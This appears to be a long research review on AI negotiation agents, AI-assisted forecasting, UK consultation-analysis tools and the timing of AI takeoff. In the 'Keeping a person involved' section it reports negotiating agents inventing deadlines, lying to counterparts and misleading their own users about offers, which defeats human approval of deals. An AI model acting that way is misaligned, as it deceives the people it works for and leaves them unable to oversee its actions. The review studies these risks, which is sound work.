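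The overall winner, NegoMate, used a method closer to ordinary good practice. Before each negotiation, it analyzed its goals, the value of each issue, its walk-away point and what the other side might want. It hid this analysis from its counterpart. NegoMate had the second-highest counterpart satisfaction in the competition and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value. People know they should prepare this way but rarely have time to before every negotiation.

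### Knowing what the other side wants

Salesforce researchers tested whether preparation helps most when an agent knows the other side's priorities in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, and some agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The table shows average results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

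| Who received the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's result improved by more than three standard errors. The seller's result got worse, though the drop is small enough to be noise, so sellers did not benefit from having the list.

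The agents' written reasoning showed that informed agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early, but they used this knowledge poorly when making offers. In the job example, a company that knows the candidate wants to stay in Boston should offer Boston in return for a lower salary. The car sellers often made this kind of concession without asking for anything in return. When they gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way.

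The final price also depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals did not become more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

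### People, language models and a simple calculating agent

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of negotiator in the same game. Each game has three players, who each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other color, each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain if the first trades blue chips for the second's green ones.

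The researchers ran the game with 216 people, with the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents, programs that update probabilities as evidence comes in. A Bayesian agent starts by treating all values as equally likely. If another player refuses to give a blue chip for a green one, the agent infers that the player values blue at 50 cents or more. It then proposes the trade that best combines its own gain with the chance that someone will accept.

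In the version with three colors, people obtained 59% of the largest possible surplus and language models 62%. Across the versions of the game, Bayesian agents averaged 74% to 80%. They made selfish proposals that others often rejected, but they learned from each rejection. GPT-4o mostly made generous offers, which other copies of the model accepted. People's offers looked fairer, but other people rejected them more often.

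The researchers programmed the rules and the range of possible values into the Bayesian agents, an advantage that diplomats lack. Each group also contained only one kind of player. GPT-4o's generosity worked well among copies of itself, but a selfish opponent might have exploited it.

### How good results and poor strategy can go together

These studies seem to disagree about how well AI negotiates, partly because they measure different things. Two agents that readily give each other what they want can produce a large joint surplus even if neither is good at getting its share. In the car sale, giving both sides the list raised their combined result from 1.096 to 1.148, but the sellers gained nothing. GPT-5's score of 0.960 with a copy of itself also measures joint surplus, so on its own it does not show that GPT-5 could hold out against a tough opponent.

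Results also depend on the model. In the job-offer case, the best and worst of the 13 models without a scaffold differed by more than 0.2. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1, neither of which was among the strongest models when the study came out in 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the car sale with the strongest current models, which may be better at using the information they have.

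A simple routine can also get good results without much strategy. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened with extreme offers and then conceded gradually, which got it both the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures.

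This is consistent with the finding that warm agents do well, because warmth is mostly about tone. An agent can thank its counterpart and ask friendly questions while conceding little on price.

A negotiator can open high and concede slowly without understanding the other side, but this tactic may work less well when circumstances change. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models in negotiations where one side has more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models started from extreme positions however much leverage they had. A company that badly needs a supplier could lose the contract by opening with an extreme demand.

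Good average results can also hide costly mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between AI agents. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay. But the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

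The agents also took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers in the same situation. Under Liang and Xu's assumptions about how much value is lost to delay, this wasted 21% to 34% of the surplus. Real software can finish several rounds in minutes, so the loss would usually be much smaller in a market. It could still be large if each round needed government approval.

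### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what to trade and at what price. The agents then posted items, haggled and made deals in a chat channel, with no further input from people. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

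The company also ran three copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know that the models differed.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. Half of the items sold for $12 or less, so these differences are noticeable. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Anthropic notes that the price effects could be overestimated, because they include only completed deals and Opus may have found better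 opportunities.

People with the weaker agent mostly did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. However, participants had just seen their results from all four markets. Someone using an agent in ordinary life would have nothing to compare with, and so would probably find a weaker agent harder to notice.

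Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of selling. A better model seems to have helped more than tougher instructions, at least among coworkers in a friendly market. If the same holds elsewhere, a small business or a poor country could lose money in many negotiations without knowing that the other side's better agent was the reason.

A model's results also depend on whether it is buying or selling. When Liang and Xu had two copies of the same model negotiate, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against models from other companies, the strongest Qwen model was the worst seller, keeping 27% of the surplus. A negotiator would have to test an agent in the role it will play, because a high score on general benchmarks may not predict how well it does in that role.

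### Keeping a person involved

People in the office market could not step in during the talks. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of letting a user do so, with another model playing the user. The study covered 11,200 negotiations with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some agents could consult the user during the talks and needed the user's consent to a deal. The others received the user's preferences at the start and worked alone.

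Agents with a user got 13.7% more on average. The largest gains came in haggling over a price and in dividing $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The gain was not significant in two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. The users therefore seem to have made the agents tougher rather than better at finding deals that benefit both sides.

Misconduct toward the other side, such as inventing deadlines or making false statements about earlier offers, roughly doubled. In 14.3% of games, agents also misled or pressured their own users. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Agents did this even when users sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and the behavior was not associated with better results.

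Requiring a person to approve deals is a common safeguard against bad ones, but it fails if the person knows only what the agent reports. The simulated users in this experiment could not see the messages between the agents. A real user could read them, or have separate software check the agent's reports against them. Real people may also ask different questions from simulated users, so the size of the problem with real people is uncertain.

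### What treaties add

Unlike a seller in these experiments, who either hands over the car or does not, a country can sign a treaty and then cheat in secret. Suppose an arms treaty is worth 20 to a country if its rival complies and −30 if the rival cheats. If the country thinks there is a 50% chance of compliance, the treaty's expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the country should refuse. If inspections raise that chance to 80%, the expected value rises to 10.

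In this example, inspections create terms both sides could accept, which better bargaining over the existing terms could not do. Penalties for cheating could have the same effect by making compliance more likely. The negotiation experiments leave out the problem of compliance because the software awards each side its payoff under the contract as soon as they agree. AI that helped countries check compliance might therefore do more for a treaty than AI that bargained well. It could also discourage lying, if agents lie more when the other side cannot check their claims.

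Governments also have to satisfy people outside the negotiation. A US president can sign a treaty that the Senate then refuses to approve. A concession that does the country little harm overall may still be impossible if it hurts a powerful industry. In the experiments, each side has a single payoff formula, so an agent never has to choose between a better deal and one that would pass a vote at home.

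Such a formula also requires each side to know what it wants. A government may have no settled view on how much trade it would give up for a slower arms race, and its ministries may disagree. In the office market, an agent working from a short description of its owner's interests bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. AI mediators can draw out people's views in more detail, but they have mostly worked with citizens who had nothing to trade.

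Walk-away options are also harder to judge in treaty talks than in the job example, where the candidate has another offer in writing. A country that refuses a treaty may face an arms race whose consequences nobody can estimate well. Better forecasts could help, but two rivals with different forecasts may still disagree about whether any deal is worth having.

### Tests with many parties

Several studies now include more than two parties, which makes negotiation more complicated. A group of ten countries has 45 pairs, and a promise to one country can affect talks with all the others.

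Of these experiments, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to diplomacy. The researchers interviewed frontline negotiators, who described building agreements through a series of small deals. The researchers also turned position papers from a climate negotiation exercise into games. In each turn, one player proposes a deal to another, and they can make irrevocable commitments. Players receive their payoffs only at the end of the game.

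This makes the order of the deals important. Suppose three countries can save a fishery only if all of them cut their catches. The first country to commit gives up some of its catch and gains nothing until the third one joins, so a negotiator that looks only at immediate gains would never commit first.

Benac and colleagues compared this short-sighted approach with several others. One assumed good outcomes would come about anyway, so it tended to avoid promises that required sacrifices. Another planned for the worst outcome and accepted early losses to secure progress. No approach did best in every kind of game. All of them were algorithms rather than language models, and every player knew exactly what the others wanted, which makes the games easier than real talks. Commitments were also permanent, so the players did not have to enforce them.

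*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes another multi-party test, LLM-Deliberation, in which parties with different priorities negotiate over several issues. Models of about GPT-4's level showed some real negotiating ability in this game and in variations of it. But a later attempt to reproduce the results found that they could change with the model and the setup. *TradeWar* (2026) covers trade talks between agents that adapt to one another in a simplified world, which its designers say is not meant for real policy advice.

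*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the messages of language models newer than Cicero with those of people in 1,000 phases of negotiation in the board game Diplomacy. The models' tactics differed substantially from people's. An unusual tactic may work well, but people may find a negotiator who uses it harder to read or trust.

In all of these multi-party tests, AI plays the negotiators. Diplomats would be more likely to use it to prepare, for example by searching for compromises that every side could accept. Organizers of mock climate talks could test this use by giving every delegation an AI adviser in a randomly chosen half of their exercises. If only some delegations in the same talks had advisers, any gains they made might come at the others' expense. The organizers could also require deals to pass a simulated vote in each country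 and let countries cheat after signing, to see how many of any additional agreements last.

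## People and institutions using these tools

Researchers have tested whether an AI adviser makes people's own forecasts more accurate.

### Forecasters with an AI assistant

In an early experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Two groups could chat with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to reason like a superforecaster for one group and to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before for the other. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

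Average error was 24% lower than in the control group with the good assistant and 28% lower with the deliberately bad one, but the difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. When the researchers excluded it, error was 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the bad one, and this difference was significant. However, they ran this analysis after seeing the data.

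When asked directly, the bad assistant predicted almost six times as many migrants as arrived and four times as many new AI papers as appeared. It probably still helped because few people know even the rough size of such numbers. On some questions, the groups' averages differed by up to a factor of 1,000 before the researchers limited the influence of extreme answers. With almost any plausible figure to go on, people would have avoided the worst of these guesses. An assistant may help less when people estimate a probability, because they cannot be wrong by nearly as much.

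A more recent pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), also measured how well AI did alone. In it, 78 people in teams of three forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 each had one of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Each person gave a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the people who had AI by how they used it.

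| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People with AI, all | 42 | 0.136 (calculated from the next three rows) |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
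| Market price | – | 0.035 |

On average, people with AI did only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Even those who mostly adopted the AI's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071. People who used AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did very well, but they may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored much higher than other AI users on curiosity and intellectual humility, and somewhat higher on reasoning tests. Their results therefore don't show that others would do as well by copying their method. Ming calls the comparison descriptive and plans a larger study that assigns people to a style of use where possible.

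Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those with ordinary models, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. They rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 out of 10, so a tool that makes people think harder may struggle to find users.

### Whether people improve on the AI

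There is no good evidence that typical users with AI now forecast better than the best AI alone. The problem extends beyond forecasting. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which language models changed how broadly and deeply people thought about strategic decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

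A person can improve on an AI system only by knowing something it doesn't or by making different mistakes. If two forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore halves the squared error when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 2% when the correlation is 0.96.

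Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5's errors and people's on ForecastBench questions. Combining GPT-5's forecasts with people's did not improve on the human forecasts after those were adjusted for calibration. But the unadjusted scores in their data, where lower is better, were 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The public scored 0.121 in ForecastBench's own results, so the paper's data are unusual in some way, and the correlation may not hold elsewhere.

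Their second test, on predicting the results of survey experiments, does not have this problem. The correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's was 0.22, and adding GPT-5's predictions reduced the error by about 3%. Asking GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer made the correlation negative and increased the reduction to about 6%. None of the other 11 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative, so prompting is not a reliable way to get an AI system to complement its user.

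Byun and Wilder also show that people can benefit from any new information an AI system provides if they know exactly how its errors relate to their own. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of benefiting only if their errors differ enough from the system's or their own forecasts are poor enough. Government officials usually lack that knowledge, because models change often and the outcomes of past decisions are slow to appear.

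Combining human and AI forecasts with a fixed formula can avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to decide case by case when to trust the AI. *AIA Forecaster* reports that combining an AI system's forecasts with market prices in this way beat the prices alone. Good Judgment also argues for using superforecasters together with AI.

*AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including Metaculus's Pros, already use language models. So when Pros and bots nearly tied in 2026, the Pros may have had some help from AI. If so, even experts added little to what AI could do alone on questions of that kind.

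Advice that improves each person's forecast can still harm a group if everyone gets the same advice. Suppose ten agencies ask one model about the risk of a flood. If the model underestimates the risk, all ten will be unprepared, whereas ten separate analysts would probably have made different mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that overall decision quality can fall when many people adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each of them. Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether their AI assistants worsened the group's combined forecast in this way and found no consistent evidence that they did.

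### Sorting responses to public consultations

The UK government has published evaluations of AI in a more routine part of policymaking, analysing written responses to public consultations. Officials or contractors read the responses, list the main themes and record which ones appear in each response, but two AI tools now do much of this work. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, and the Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult.

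Both teams measure agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For one response, it is twice the number of themes both readers chose, divided by the sum of the numbers each chose. If the AI chooses themes A and B and a person chooses A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8.

| Tool and test | Did people see the AI's themes first? | Agreement between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
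| CAT, 7 questions from live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, UK consultation on disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |

The CAT figures come from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Agreement was much higher when people started from the AI's answer. Different questions may explain part of the difference, but people also tend not to change an answer that looks reasonable. The lower figure is the better guide to how often CAT and a person would independently choose the same themes.

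In the blind test, CAT found about 90% of the themes that people had found, but about 29% of the themes it assigned were ones that people had not found. Reviewers of the live consultations said it sometimes "read too much between the lines". People also disagree about such judgments, and where two people had coded the same responses, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other.

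The comparison with human disagreement is less convincing for Consult. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses on disability benefits, while pairs of reviewers gave identical themes for 65%. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

But both reviewers in each pair had started from Consult's themes. If each left those themes unchanged on 73% of responses, and the two decided independently and never made the same change, they would match each other on only 53% of responses (0.73 × 0.73). Consult would therefore match the reviewers more often than they matched each other, even if its themes were mediocre. The median review took 19 seconds, so some reviewers may not have looked hard for mistakes. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official account of the Scottish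 trial, gives a similar median of 23 seconds.

For policy, the ranking of themes usually matters more than the exact counts. The reviewers' changes moved the average theme by half a place, and only 4 of 140 common themes moved more than two places. In CAT's blind test, the rankings also agreed well overall, but much less well on a question where many themes were about equally common. When themes are that close, an official should not make much of the difference between the third and fifth most common complaints, whether people or AI did the counting.

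### Hours saved and decisions changed

The time savings are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT has saved about 15,000 hours on 200,000 responses, or 4.5 minutes per response. That seems high for responses that average about 40 words, even allowing for the work of drawing up the themes. The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have analyzed every response rigorously, but the department says governments sometimes read only a sample when a consultation is very large. In those cases CAT saves less time than the estimate suggests, but it makes the analysis more complete.

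An independent review of the water industry in England and Wales used the AI tool Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The government says the tool helped to "speed up" its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

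The announcement also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it is easier to match either of two answers than to match one. The announcement's F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller lead. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* reports that a check on a sample of responses also found close agreement.

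Abolishing a regulator is a major decision, but the government claims only that AI made it faster. The commission's staff also read important stakeholders' responses themselves, and policy experts wrote the recommendations. If a tool sorts responses as people would, it should seldom change a decision, except by getting the results to officials sooner or by covering responses that nobody would otherwise have read.

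To show that AI had changed the content of a decision, a government would need a record of what officials favored before they saw the AI's output and why they changed their minds. It could also have two teams draft recommendations from the same responses, one with the AI's analysis and one without. Governments often keep advice confidential, so AI may already have influenced decisions without outsiders knowing.

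Figures on use have the same limitation. At its peak, 5,330 UK officials used Redbox, a government AI tool for summarizing documents and drafting briefings. The government has since stopped developing it because commercial products now do similar work. The government says one of these products, Microsoft Copilot, could save each official two weeks a year, but the estimate doesn't show whether officials would spend that time on better analysis or on more routine paperwork.

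Online discussions can give officials a better way to check an AI summary than free-text responses do. On the platform Polis, for example, people vote on one another's short statements, and software groups those who vote alike. Organizers can use the votes to check a claim in an AI summary that both sides of a dispute support a proposal. In a citizens' assembly, members can correct a summary of their discussion before it reaches the government. These checks make a summary more trustworthy, but the government can still ignore it.

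### Profits from trading and negotiation

Trading profits could be evidence that AI forecasts are useful, because traders have a strong reason to act on good forecasts. Alexander reports claims that the founders of two AI forecasting companies made in conversation in July 2026. Preseen's founder said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch's founder said its portfolio, designed not to depend on whether the whole market rises, was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims but does not present audited records.

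If the Kalshi figures are right, any one trader would be unlikely to get this result by luck. If every bet breaks even on average, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. Someone might still manage it by luck if tens of thousands of people tried. The greater uncertainty is whether the figures are complete. Full records of this account and the company's others would show whether it added money later or had losses elsewhere.

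Luck could more easily explain the stock market result. Suppose 100 firms with no skill run such portfolios, and their yearly returns vary around the market's with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of them would typically beat the market by about 25 points. Successful firms are also more likely to publicize their results. FutureSearch's founder said its systems had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, which would make luck a less likely explanation if an independent record confirmed it.

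The public record is mixed. A Preseen bot finished first in a Metaculus tournament on financial markets, ahead of all the human entrants. The Preseen bot that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup was 40th partway through the summer Cup. Dominus found that no system on ForecastBench significantly beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests.

Even real profits would be weak evidence that a system can advise a government. Alexander points out that AI can check hundreds of markets a week and exploit mistakes too small to be worth a person's time. This requires speed and diligence more than unusual insight. The opportunities also run out. Preseen's founder said it could not repeat its gain, because little easy money was left on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for it. Chen and colleagues cite a similar pattern in the stock market, where GPT-4's ability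 to predict returns from company news declined as more investors adopted language models.

Companies also use bots to negotiate with suppliers, and selection can make the reported savings misleading here too. Suppose a bot contacts 100 suppliers, 60 agree to new terms, and the average saving among those 60 is 3%. If the suppliers are equally large, the saving across all 100 is only 1.8%. If the company had never negotiated with these suppliers before, some of the saving comes simply from asking, and a form letter might have achieved that too. A fair test would assign similar suppliers at random to the bot or to human buyers and include failed talks in the results.

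Such agents may be limited less by bargaining skill than by how well they know what their owners want. Chen and colleagues describe Project Swap, in which AI agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. Measured by people's own rankings of the books, the results averaged 0.55, when 0.89 was possible. About 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents knew their owners' preferences only imprecisely, so better negotiating alone would have closed little of the gap. In Anthropic's office market, a better model got better prices, but prices measure bargaining, which is a different part of the problem.

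### Why good forecasts go unused

Superforecasters were available for years before AI caught up with them, but few institutions consulted them, and only on a few decisions. One reason was that a team of superforecasters is slow and expensive. FutureSearch gave Alexander a forecast about colds in five minutes for $8. At that price, forecasting ten outcomes for each of 20 policy options would cost an official $1,600.

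AI also makes it easier to ask the right question. A person who hires forecasters has to agree with them in advance on exactly what a question means, and may learn weeks later that a slightly different one would have been more useful. With AI, the person can revise the question and ask again. But when the person is choosing between policies, the answer will help only if the system is good at forecasting the effects of each policy.

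Officials then have to persuade their colleagues to take a forecast seriously. Alexander thinks AI will make this easier, which is plausible but untested. He argues that a well-known product needs less explanation than a team of strangers, and that people who find "11%" absurdly precise from a human expert may accept it from a machine.

Cheap advice does not remove political obstacles. A minister who expects to lose an election by closing a popular but dangerous plant would still expect to lose it after seeing a more accurate estimate of the danger. Alexander notes that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and doubts that one more expert would stop them. He also sees intelligent people, including some who build AI systems, publicly make claims that a chatbot would have corrected if they had asked, even though they have had free access to one for years.

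Officials who get an instant forecast may lose part of what made forecasting useful, because they don't work through the question themselves. Harford argues that decision makers benefit from doing that work, much as students learn by writing their own essays. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized.

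In Ming's pilot, the people who used AI to check a guess they had already made were the least accurate of all. Ming's notes suggest that they used the AI to firm up their views, while the most accurate group asked what might prove the forecast wrong. Each group had only nine people, so this is a hypothesis to test, but it suggests that officials who make their own forecast first should ask the AI for the strongest case against it before asking whether the forecast is right.

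## Whether the help would come in time and be trusted

An AI adviser that arrives after the main decisions is of little use, even to an official who can use it well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that takeoff would bring many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including on new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, and that people could not always leave them to future AI systems. For example, an excellent adviser that arrives in 2028 could not help a company that has to decide in 2027 whether to let AI run its research unsupervised.

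### The case for starting now

The case for building tools for foresight and agreement early rests on three premises:

- AI can become good at this work before it gains the abilities that make takeoff dangerous.
- People who work on the tools now can bring them forward.
- Better foresight and easier agreement would change how takeoff goes.

Forethought argues that speeding up useful AI even slightly could matter, because it could change which ability arrives first. Suppose AI that can do research without people would arrive in April, and a system that can help rival states draft and monitor a treaty would arrive in June. Bringing the treaty system forward by three months would reverse the order. People can often speed up useful AI without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require rivals to agree.

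In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden explains why foresight might help prevent an AI takeover. Almost nobody in power wants AI to take over, but many underestimate the risk, so Finnveden attributes most of the danger to "unforced errors". Finnveden would put the risk at less than half his current estimate if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. But that reduction assumes people in general judge the risk correctly, and a tool would correct only some people's judgment.

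### Why the useful abilities may come later

Finnveden distinguishes understanding the world, which includes forecasting and policy, from building technology, which includes coding and AI research. People who build technology usually get clearer feedback. They can more often use exact mathematical models, work on one part of a problem at a time and ignore politics.

Finnveden lists these differences to show that people could advance understanding separately, but they are also reasons to expect AI to get good at building first. A programmer can find out within minutes whether a change made a program faster, while a government may wait years to learn whether a policy worked.

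The record so far fits this pattern. In 2026 AI nearly matched top forecasters on short-term questions, whose answers soon become known. Nobody has shown that AI has comparable skill at predicting the effects of policies. Meanwhile, AI already seems to be speeding up work on AI itself.

A tool can be useful before it matches the best experts. Forethought is fairly confident that people could already build several very useful tools with current models but haven't. A system that reliably found contradictions in a draft treaty might help negotiators long before it could judge whether the treaty was wise.

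### How much AI speeds up AI research

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published a version of this loss for 13 of its models, measured on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

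This is evidence that progress sped up, but not that AI caused the speedup. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. After failing to scale up pretraining for two years, OpenAI may have solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data.

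METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is more relevant, because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. But according to Lorica, the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence.

A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI is still poor at coming up with new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking AI agents to invent a training method that would work as well as one human researchers had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method before. Two newer models that already knew about it did better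 but still didn't match it.

Epoch tested only one invention, so agents might do better on others. The result is also compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the main ideas. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers.

### Whether late 2026 is still before takeoff

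Some of the evidence suggests takeoff has begun. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is AI research moving twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees they posed little risk of catastrophe.

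Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes the square of that, or four to nine times as much labor.
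3. The easiest ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so researchers need still more help to keep it up. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve. If either figure is right, AI is in one sense doing most of the research labor, because the same people would get only about a tenth as much done without it.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If they do, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times as much labor (2.5²), but if labor matters three times as much as experiments, it takes only 3.4 times as much.

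Other evidence suggests that takeoff has not begun. AI led about a quarter of the work of making Anthropic's models in August 2026, but Globaia notes that a person approved the results and that no part was fully automatic. People still chose what to work on. The strongest public models also fall short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

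Since takeoff means that AI does most AI research, late 2026 still seems to be before takeoff, though this may not last long. If the current pace at Anthropic holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model from the *AI 2027* team predicts four to five years' worth. Globaia notes that METR's evidence fits both. It also cites analysts who would expect superintelligence around 2030 if the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

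Faster progress would also shorten any head start. Suppose that at the old pace a useful tool would arrive 12 months before a dangerous one. At double the pace, the gap would be six months, and at four to five times the pace, it would be three months or less. That is enough time to run thousands of forecasts, but probably not enough to negotiate a treaty.

### Whether early work would last

Early tools may soon be obsolete. Finnveden expects much of the work on improving AI forecasting to stop mattering within a couple of years, because stronger general models will forecast better without it. If AI can soon do the development work too, people could wait and build the tools then with less effort.

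Some preparation takes time however good AI becomes. Building a track record on questions about events a year away takes a year, so a system that starts forecasting in 2028 cannot have one until 2029. Developers must also plan ahead to test long-range forecasting on past events. Finnveden suggests feeding a model its training data in date order, so that developers could save versions trained only on data up to a given year. They would have to choose this order before training started, and test it on smaller models first to check that the ordering did no harm.

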